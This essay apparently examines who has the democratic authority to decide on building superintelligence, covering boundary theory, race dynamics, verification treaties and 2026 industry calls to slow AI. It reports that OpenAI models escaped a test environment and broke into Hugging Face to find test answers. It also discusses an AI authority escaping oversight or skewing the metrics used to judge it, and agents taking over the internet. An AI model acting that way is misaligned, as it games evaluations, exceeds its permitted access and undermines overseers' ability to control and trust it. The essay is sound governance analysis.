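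The political philosopher Robert Goodin is among the principle's best-known defenders. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he asks what could justify our usual practice of voting with our neighbours. People who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more reliably and about more things. Goodin thinks these dealings are the real reason for making decisions together, and that living nearby was only ever a rough sign of them. That sign has become unreliable, because a government that dumps its farm surpluses abroad or goes to war can do more to a stranger on another continent than to most of its own citizens. Goodin concludes that the stranger should get a vote on such matters.

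Advanced AI fits this reasoning better than farm surpluses do. A superintelligence trained in Texas could kill a Peruvian as easily as a Texan.

Goodin adds that the all-affected principle identifies who should vote on a question, but not which questions should go to a vote, and he accepts that majorities should keep out of some private matters altogether. In Nozick's example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect their lives more than most elections do, yet none of them gets a vote on whom she marries. A developer might similarly say that what it does with its own computers is its own business.

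The comparison works for some effects of AI but not others. The rejected suitors had no right to what they lost. Companies likewise have no right to keep their customers, so a developer needs no public vote to release a chatbot that takes customers from a rival. But people do have a right not to be killed, and citizens of a democracy have a right to govern themselves. The all-affected principle therefore supports a public decision about superintelligence much more clearly than one about the next chatbot.

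### Who the people are

A public decision requires settling who belongs to the public, and a vote cannot settle this because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* sets out the three main answers: give a say to everyone a decision affects, everyone subjected to it, or everyone who shares certain national, social or cultural ties. In her view, neither affectedness nor subjection can settle every case.

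For an American decision about AGI, the three answers produce very different electorates. Shared national ties would limit the vote to Americans. Subjection to the law would add some foreigners, because American rules on advanced chips also bind manufacturers abroad that use American technology. Goodin observes that states often write laws that bind people abroad, for example against counterfeiting and terrorism. Affectedness would extend the vote to everyone alive.

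Critics object that the all-affected principle expands the electorate so far that the principle becomes useless. In 2007, Goodin argued that we cannot tell whom a decision will affect until we know what the voters will choose, so the electorate has to include everyone the decision might affect. That gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats this as the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle therefore cannot set the boundaries of the electorate, which was its original purpose. This is a serious problem for local decisions, such as a parking scheme in Leeds, but it matters much less for superintelligence, which could plainly affect every living person, so nobody would have to be excluded.

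A national decision would still have some value, because American voters have more power over the leading developers than any other electorate, and their representatives can bind American companies. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and an American referendum would represent the other 96% no better than Anthropic's board does. This problem is worse if Americans vote to go ahead than if they vote to stop, because foreigners have a stronger claim not to be endangered than to be given a new technology. Bostrom would reply that a halt would also cause deaths abroad by delaying cures.

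A worldwide vote on AGI raises the question of whether everyone's vote should count equally. Goodin defends one person, one vote on the grounds that representatives decide many issues, and people's stakes roughly even out across them. A farmer has more at stake in farm policy, for example, and a teacher in school policy. That defence fails for a body that decides only one issue, such as a water board, and it would fail for a global vote on AGI for the same reason. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses two alternatives. Votes could be weighted by how much the decision affects each voter, or everyone could receive the same amount of voting power and use more of it on the decisions they care about.

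Weighting votes by stakes would be unworkable here. Young and old people could each claim the larger stake, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. Since extinction would kill everyone, equal votes are probably good enough.

Goodin would prefer a new tier of elected government above nations, with power only over matters that lower tiers cannot handle. For instance, schools could decide whether pupils may use chatbots, while the higher tier decided how fast the most capable models improve. No such government exists, and an assembly of citizens from around the world would be a much weaker substitute.

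Future generations have more at stake than anyone, but they cannot vote. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. However, future generations can never correct the proxies who speak for them. A proxy voting on AI would also have to guess what kind of people will exist, since that depends partly on the decision. A proxy who expects trillions of happy digital minds would vote very differently from one who hopes for a quiet farming society.

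### Who defined the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk, came to think that their field had been speaking for humanity without much right to. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a small and unusual group defined existential risk for everyone. They call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to become something better than human, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else.

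These beliefs entered the field through its definitions. Bostrom, who wrote the most influential one, considered it an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. This puts a billion years of equal and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. Later definitions refer more vaguely to the loss of humanity's "potential", which someone still has to define.

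Their evidence that the group is unrepresentative is stronger on funding than on moral views or gender. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey sampled existential risk researchers. On funding, the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. Most of the field was also in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

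The group's values matter because they affect what it recommends. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord judged that AI was the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommended research on making AGI safe rather than stopping or delaying its development. Cremer and Kemp note that the same field is more willing to halt dangerous biological research, and suggest this is because AGI, unlike experiments on viruses, is central to the future these writers hope for. A person who doesn't share that hope has much less reason to accept the risk.

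Remedies can be just as contentious. Bostrom once discussed protecting civilisation from easily made weapons by having everyone wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that officials would monitor. People who share his fear of such weapons can still think the tags would be worse.

Physicists faced a similar complaint when they considered whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the scientists the laboratories chose to consult judged acceptable risk by their personal standards, which might not match general opinion.

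Some parts of Cremer and Kemp's charge have held up better than others. The Future of Life Institute, which has billionaire donors, now campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so rich donors do not always favour building it, but a small group still chose the question. Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, and that most people would agree extinction should be avoided. Their criticism is therefore weakest on extinction itself and much stronger on what else counts as a catastrophe, how much danger a cure for ageing would justify, and which freedoms people should give up for safety.

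They want citizens' assemblies to examine the field's policy recommendations, and a wider public to approve them. They argue partly that diverse groups reason better, citing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers could beat a group of the best individuals. But the problem-solvers in that model all agree on what a good solution would be, so the result is more relevant to estimating the chance of a catastrophe than to deciding whether the benefits are worth the risk, where people disagree about the goal.

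### Whether governments have already decided

An obvious reply to Lazar and Pascal is that democracies have already made the choice. Elected legislatures could forbid AGI and have not done so, and in a free country people may generally do what the law does not prohibit. American voters could also take AI policy into account in 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Trump won and repealed it. Few people voted for him because of AI, but a government's fisheries policy is legitimate even though few people vote because of it.

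This reply is partly persuasive. Lazar and Pascal say that letting companies pursue AGI on their own is "self-evidently undemocratic", which is too strong when an elected president openly supports the companies.

But a legislature's inaction means different things for different technologies. New medicines and nuclear reactors need official approval, so they stay prohibited by default if the legislature does nothing. AI developers can proceed without approval, though Congress never voted to let them. Elections also justify a government's ordinary choices partly because voters can replace the government and reverse those choices, but the next election would be no remedy if superintelligence cannot be undone. Congress's inaction is reasonable authority for selling today's chatbots, but very weak authority for an irreversible step that nobody has put to the voters, and it gives no authority over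 people in other countries.

### Whether more participation would help

People who want to "democratise AI" may want different things. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises Elizabeth Seger's classification, which distinguishes wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, wider benefits from it, and democratic decisions about it. A company that gives everyone a free chatbot widens the use of AI, but Lazar and Pascal are asking for democratic decisions about it.

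The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes one version of that demand, which is that more people should take part more directly in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
- Participation uses up resources, which leads to injustice.
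- It is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it.

The third objection is that a process open to everyone can end up serving the people who were already powerful. A single parent with two jobs has far less time for hearings on the design of AI models than a lobbyist does. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises a similar worry about the burden on citizens and favors indirect democratic oversight.

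The first two objections are more convincing for everyday software than for superintelligence. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, courts and financial regulators can already deal with unfair decisions. But developers don't need any American agency's approval to train a more capable model, so a public decision on that would not duplicate existing oversight. The need for legitimacy is also especially clear when a technology might kill people or take over their government.

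Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend participation on different grounds, arguing that listening to people is part of treating them as equals, whether or not it improves the result. They draw on research in courts and elsewhere, which found that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavourable one, if they think the procedure was fair and they had a chance to speak. In one experiment they describe, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had groups divide goods with the help of an algorithm. People did not think the algorithm was fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change its allocation, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

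Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may have discovered that the allocation was already the best available. But if people feel better about a decision after discussing it and leaving it unchanged, a company could also win acceptance with a consultation that never had any chance of changing its plans. Someone still has to check whether a procedure is fair, because participants' feeling heard is good evidence only that it seems fair to them.

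Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions, and says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. Lazar and Pascal allow citizens to govern through representatives. If Congress debated AGI openly and then created a licensing agency that answered to it, both sides would have much of what they want. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also think that many sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. The objections to mass participation are good reasons to choose the procedure carefully, but they do not show that companies should decide alone.

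### Whether a majority may take the risk

A democratic decision might also be terrible. Voters could be so excited by promised cures, or so afraid of China, that they approve a reckless programme.

Cremer and Kemp think this is unlikely, because voters who understand a risk of mass death will not tolerate it. They point out that democracies prevent famines and that the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. Citizens have also often been more cautious than experts about genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

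The evidence on nuclear weapons is less reassuring than Cremer and Kemp suggest. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved. The victims would have been foreigners, which suggests that voters are a good safeguard mainly for themselves. Cremer and Kemp may still be right about extinction, since an AI that endangers everyone would endanger the voters too, but they are less likely to be right about a programme whose dangers fall mostly on other countries.

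Most versions of democratic theory limit what a majority may do. A 51% vote to kill the other 49%, for example, would have no authority. A vote to build superintelligence at a 5% risk of extinction is harder to classify, because the majority would share the danger. Still, the outvoted minority would have far more at stake than people who lose a vote over a motorway, and they could never get the decision reversed. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before going ahead. The United States already requires much more than that to amend its constitution, even though amendments can be repealed.

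Michael Dickens, who favours a pause in frontier AI development, worries about majorities for another reason. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) objects to a superintelligence that would carry out whatever most people wanted, because it could force everyone to live as the majority preferred. He also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence. These positions are consistent because a religious minority can practise its faith without affecting others much, so the majority should not decide the matter, whereas building superintelligence affects everyone.

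### Expertise and the right to rule

AI researchers know much more about AI than most voters, who should usually listen to them on technical questions. Some people would go further and leave the decision to the experts. The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may be right that her neighbour should stop smoking, but she may not lock up his cigarettes. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

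Leading AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous their work is. Even if they agreed, they could not use their expertise in how AI systems behave to determine how much risk a stranger should accept in exchange for a longer life.

Estlund's point applies to a very capable AI as much as to the people who build it. Lazar and Pascal worry that even a safe and obedient AGI could end democracy. If AGI is better than most people at every cognitive task, it will probably be better at writing and enforcing rules. Schools, companies and public agencies would have good reason to let it do so. People would then be tempted to let it choose which problems to tackle, and later set society's priorities. They might finally give it general authority to act for them because new threats were arriving too quickly for people to handle.

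Lazar and Pascal do not think human supervisors would prevent this. They exaggerate in saying that automating a task and relying on people to step in at critical moments fails in every field. Pilots supervise autopilots for most of a flight, and commercial flying is very safe. But pilots practise taking over and can tell when a plane is losing height, while a legislator may have no comparable way to tell that an AI is managing the economy badly.

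Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, has examined this problem in more detail. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Its makers have succeeded in getting it to try to do its job. A constitution limits its powers, people have the legal right to shut it down, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost then applies six tests, each of which he has already tried out on an existing institution:

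| Test | Existing institution | Problem for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk-scoring software in criminal sentencing | Citizens could not follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers could not judge its performance |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It would have to accept limits it could overcome |
| Freedom from domination | The European Commission | It could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never did |
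| Limited scope | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Its success would be a reason to give it more to do |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything would depend on a single system |

Central banks show how people can control experts who know more than they do. A central bank publishes minutes, its head answers questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when the head's term ends. These checks work separately, so questioning may still reveal a mistake when the minutes are vague. But they all rely on legislators and their economists being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. Rost argues that if an AI were so far ahead that nobody could tell whether it was doing well, the checks would all fail together. The AI might also be able to influence the statistics that people used to judge it.

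Rost considers the objection that this result was inevitable, because he took his tests from democratic theory and applied them to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing the accountability test. This shows that the tests are not rigged against experts in general, but it does not fully answer the objection. Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to control it, so it is close to true by definition that they cannot hold it to account.

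A gap may take longer to become radical in this sense than Rost's analysis suggests, because people can often check work they could not have done themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still tell whether her limp is gone. Rost himself suggests limiting any such authority to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another.

His account of how the limits would wear away is more troubling, because no one has to break the rules. A legislature sees that the AI has handled treaties well and puts it in charge of pandemic response, then banking. Each transfer could have majority support and be perfectly democratic. A later majority that wanted the powers back would have to judge whether people could still do the work, probably with the AI's advice.

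## Whether anyone can choose the pace

A public decision to slow AI down would be pointless if nobody could carry it out. Lazar and Pascal assumed that people could, but many in the industry have doubted it. Some think technology advances whatever anyone decides. Others think rivals would continue anyway, or that AI develops too fast for any democracy to keep up.

### Whether progress can be stopped

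In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that the forces driving AI forward were too powerful to stop, but that people could still steer AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, and that such systems almost emerge by themselves given enough data and computing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The chips are much harder to obtain than the know-how, so a government that controlled them could slow anyone who needed them. Even if someone is bound to build superintelligence eventually, it matters a great deal whether that happens in three years or thirty. Dave Karpf, who has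 long written about technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

The US government exercised some of this control in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both interventions restricted access to finished models but left the companies free to train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the government could also require American companies to slow development "with essentially no further preparation". A reader of its blog replied that no law allows this. If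 the reader is right, Congress would have to pass one, which would be difficult but not impossible.

### What people have held back before

People who reject inevitability usually cite a handful of historical cases:

| Case | What people restrained | For how long | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Almost none at first |
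| Human cloning | Making cloned babies | Since 1997 | Mostly through legislatures |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit, national claims to territory in space | Since 1967 | Little beyond ratification |
| Nuclear treaties | Tests above ground, the spread of weapons to new countries | Since 1963 and 1970 | Mass protest against fallout |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing and stockpiling germ weapons | Since 1975, with a huge secret breach | Little |

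The 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, ended a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, though people often remember it as starting one. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics that they did not naturally have. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At Asilomar, about 140 people, mostly biologists, replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. The US government issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the work proved safer than many had feared.

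The public hardly took part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Ordinary people had a say only in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a board of residents, most of them without scientific training. After long hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Of all these cases, Cambridge's comes closest to an informed public setting the pace of research, though only in one city.

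Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The US Congress never passed a national ban, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly. A single laboratory can still break such a norm. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

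The military treaties have a more mixed record. The superpowers gave up little by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, since missiles on the ground could already reach any city. The nuclear treaties achieved more. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Public pressure also helped end most tests above ground. Parents in St Louis sent researchers hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, which showed that children were absorbing radioactive strontium from fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground and improving their weapons, and their combined stockpile grew until the mid-1980s. Their treaties of the 1960s limited how they tested and who else could get the bomb. A limit on the pace of AI would have to restrain the progress of the leaders themselves.

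The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not require routine inspections, which might have exposed the programme.

These cases refute the general claim that people cannot hold a technology back. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of them, like cloning, concern things that few companies could have sold. Nuclear power is closer to AI in that respect. Italian voters turned against it in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. But Italy could buy electricity from its neighbours, and no enemy gained an advantage over it by keeping its own reactors, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would have more to fear from enemies that kept it.

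### The race argument

According to the race argument, slowing down only gives the lead to a less careful rival. American companies make this argument about one another, and American politicians make it about China. Even a developer who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone may conclude that the safest course is to build it before someone more reckless does.

Amodei is most worried about authoritarian states. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which a government could put to work on weapons, drones and intelligence. He suggests that a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make a dictatorship's control over its own people permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense even if nobody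 died, so people who care about existential risk should take the argument seriously.

In September he warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would "pull ahead" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Berkowitz saw no sign of similar second thoughts in China. When asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

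If Amodei is right, his argument limits how long democracies can delay, but it gives them no reason to go as fast as possible. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By Amodei's reasoning, it could use most of those months to work on safety. It could not do so again unless it rebuilt its lead, which is partly why Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports. If the leader slowed down, its followers might also have less to copy.

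Other critics question how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

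Amodei's argument is weakest on that last question. The more power AI confers, the more dangerous it is to rush its development, and a country that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from having built it first. Amodei could answer that a Chinese developer might also lose control, so stopping American companies would not be enough to keep Americans safe. Both points favour the two countries slowing down together, if they can.

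### Two games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the best-known of game theory's simple models for situations like this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argues that the AI race is closer to a stag hunt. The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

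The two games differ in how much a side gains by racing while its rival paces. In this table, each number is the value of an outcome to the side making the choice, and higher is better:

| Choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Suppose one side thinks there is a probability p that the other will pace. Pacing is then worth 4p on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth

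3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pacing is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means that p must be above two-thirds. A side that trusts its rival a little less than that will race, although it would have preferred a shared slowdown. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth

5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

This is more than 4p for every possible value of p, so a side does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pace.

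The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is about the value of racing alone. Landemore and Tang think that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included", so they would give it a low value. Trump's remark implies a high one. Amodei's essays could support either value, since he believes that a large lead could decide a war and also that building AI too fast is reckless. Which game the AI race resembles therefore depends partly on how dangerous the players think AI is. If a government became convinced that it could not control superintelligence, it would have much less to gain by building it first. Voters who reached the same conclusion could push their government toward it.

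Convincing one government would not be enough. Suppose Washington valued a solo lead at 3 but mistakenly believed Beijing valued one at 5. Washington would race because it expected Beijing to race. Beijing might be making the same mistake about Washington.

### What verification would change

In a stag hunt, verification alone can solve the problem. If each side can see that the other is limiting its pace, the fear that drives them to race disappears.

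In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if the other side can respond to cheating, because knowing that a rival is pacing still leaves the temptation to overtake it. For example, a cheat might get 5 until the other side finds out, and 2 from then on because both sides race. If discovery comes after a fraction f of the period, cheating is worth 2 + 3f on average. That is less than the 4 from honest pacing whenever f is below two-thirds, so inspectors who catch cheats early can make cheating a bad choice. The calculation assumes that the honest side can catch up, which may be false if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and a few weeks' head start becomes decisive.

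Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, have drafted a treaty that shows what inspectors might do. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. It would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which would need its approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would cover new models on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside a monitored site.

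Large collections of chips are expensive, scarce and fairly conspicuous, so inspectors would have an easier job with AI than with germ weapons. The treaty would also restrict some research, which is harder to monitor, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of calculations. It would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips and probably less reliable. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and warn that advances in AI could make compliance harder to verify.

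Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a much weaker form of verification, in which outside evaluators get the same sort of access as employees. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, because the evaluators work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against thresholds the companies set. They want a witness whom all sides trust, and propose a citizens' assembly for the role.

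The race among American companies is easier to stop than the one with China, because Congress could bind all the companies with a single law. But Landemore and Tang observe that American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against such a law.

### Whether democracy is too slow

Amodei begins *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing legislatures dealing with AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits have to persuade him to defend his forest while an army is cutting it down. Congress can take several years to act, Amodei writes, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses. He worries that policymakers' early steps are already at least a year behind.

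He does not conclude that companies should decide instead. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also describes public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should" and rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing.

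*Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a reply to the essay, accepts that timing is a problem, since developers learn how to improve their models from week to week. But it adds that slowness is often a virtue, because institutions use the time to consult and compromise. Another reply, *When Power Writes the Rules*, points out that Amodei compares himself to the hobbit who sees the danger and tries to wake the trees. The comparison flatters him, because the hobbits were not cutting down the forest, whereas Anthropic is one of the companies setting the speed that Congress cannot match. The trees in the novel also prove fast enough, since they debate for three days and then destroy the enemy's fortress.

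When AI moves too fast for Congress, people can speed up Congress or slow down AI. The mismatch alone doesn't justify leaving Congress out. Federal delay is a bigger problem with AI than with new medicines because AI developers, unlike drug makers, don't need approval and can continue in the meantime.

Democracies can also act quickly when they are alarmed. In March 2020, two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency, Congress passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. Legislators could set conditions once and have an agency apply them, so they would not have to vote on every model.

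The objection is stronger in an emergency. If AI agents were already spreading across the internet, no assembly could meet in time, so citizens would have to debate beforehand when officials should order a halt. Amodei fairly warns that rules made too early may aim at the wrong dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he says that minor requirements can easily take up 95% of the effort. This is a good reason to let an agency revise the details, but a weaker reason for legislators to wait.

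### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei did not always want more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and that it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but legislators could also have used the time, and might then have been less far behind in June 2026.

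Axios traces the change of mood to a series of disclosures. On 4 June, Anthropic revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development together. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

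A week later, employees of the leading American developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

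The letter's signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Stan's article explains that the letter "is not a call to stop", though headlines about insiders and a slowdown could give the opposite impression. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to. More than 1,300 people soon signed, but Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, still had to ask what "pacing" meant.

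By early September some of them were asking for more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In *Pacing consensus*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) welcomed this but thought the issue too abstract to interest politicians. A week later Berkowitz reported that members of Congress, with midterm elections 51 days away, were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws had also urged the companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to agree at once on a common framework for pacing. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives"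 and announced that he was leaving the industry.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

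1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk responded "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction that evening. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test each one properly. None of this amounted to a pause, but Amodei thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. He also wrote that society needed more time for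 "the necessary public deliberations", but his three steps give tasks only to companies, evaluators and governments.

Critics on opposite sides distrusted the proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A leading company may sincerely fear an accident and still benefit from a slowdown that keeps competitors behind. At the end of September, Trump got the companies to sign his voluntary accord on safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a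 start".

International efforts have been no more binding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

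The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may be more useful than either appeal. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a few weeks before they agreed to stop nuclear tests above ground.

### What has slowed

Anthropic has announced the clearest delays. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait later.

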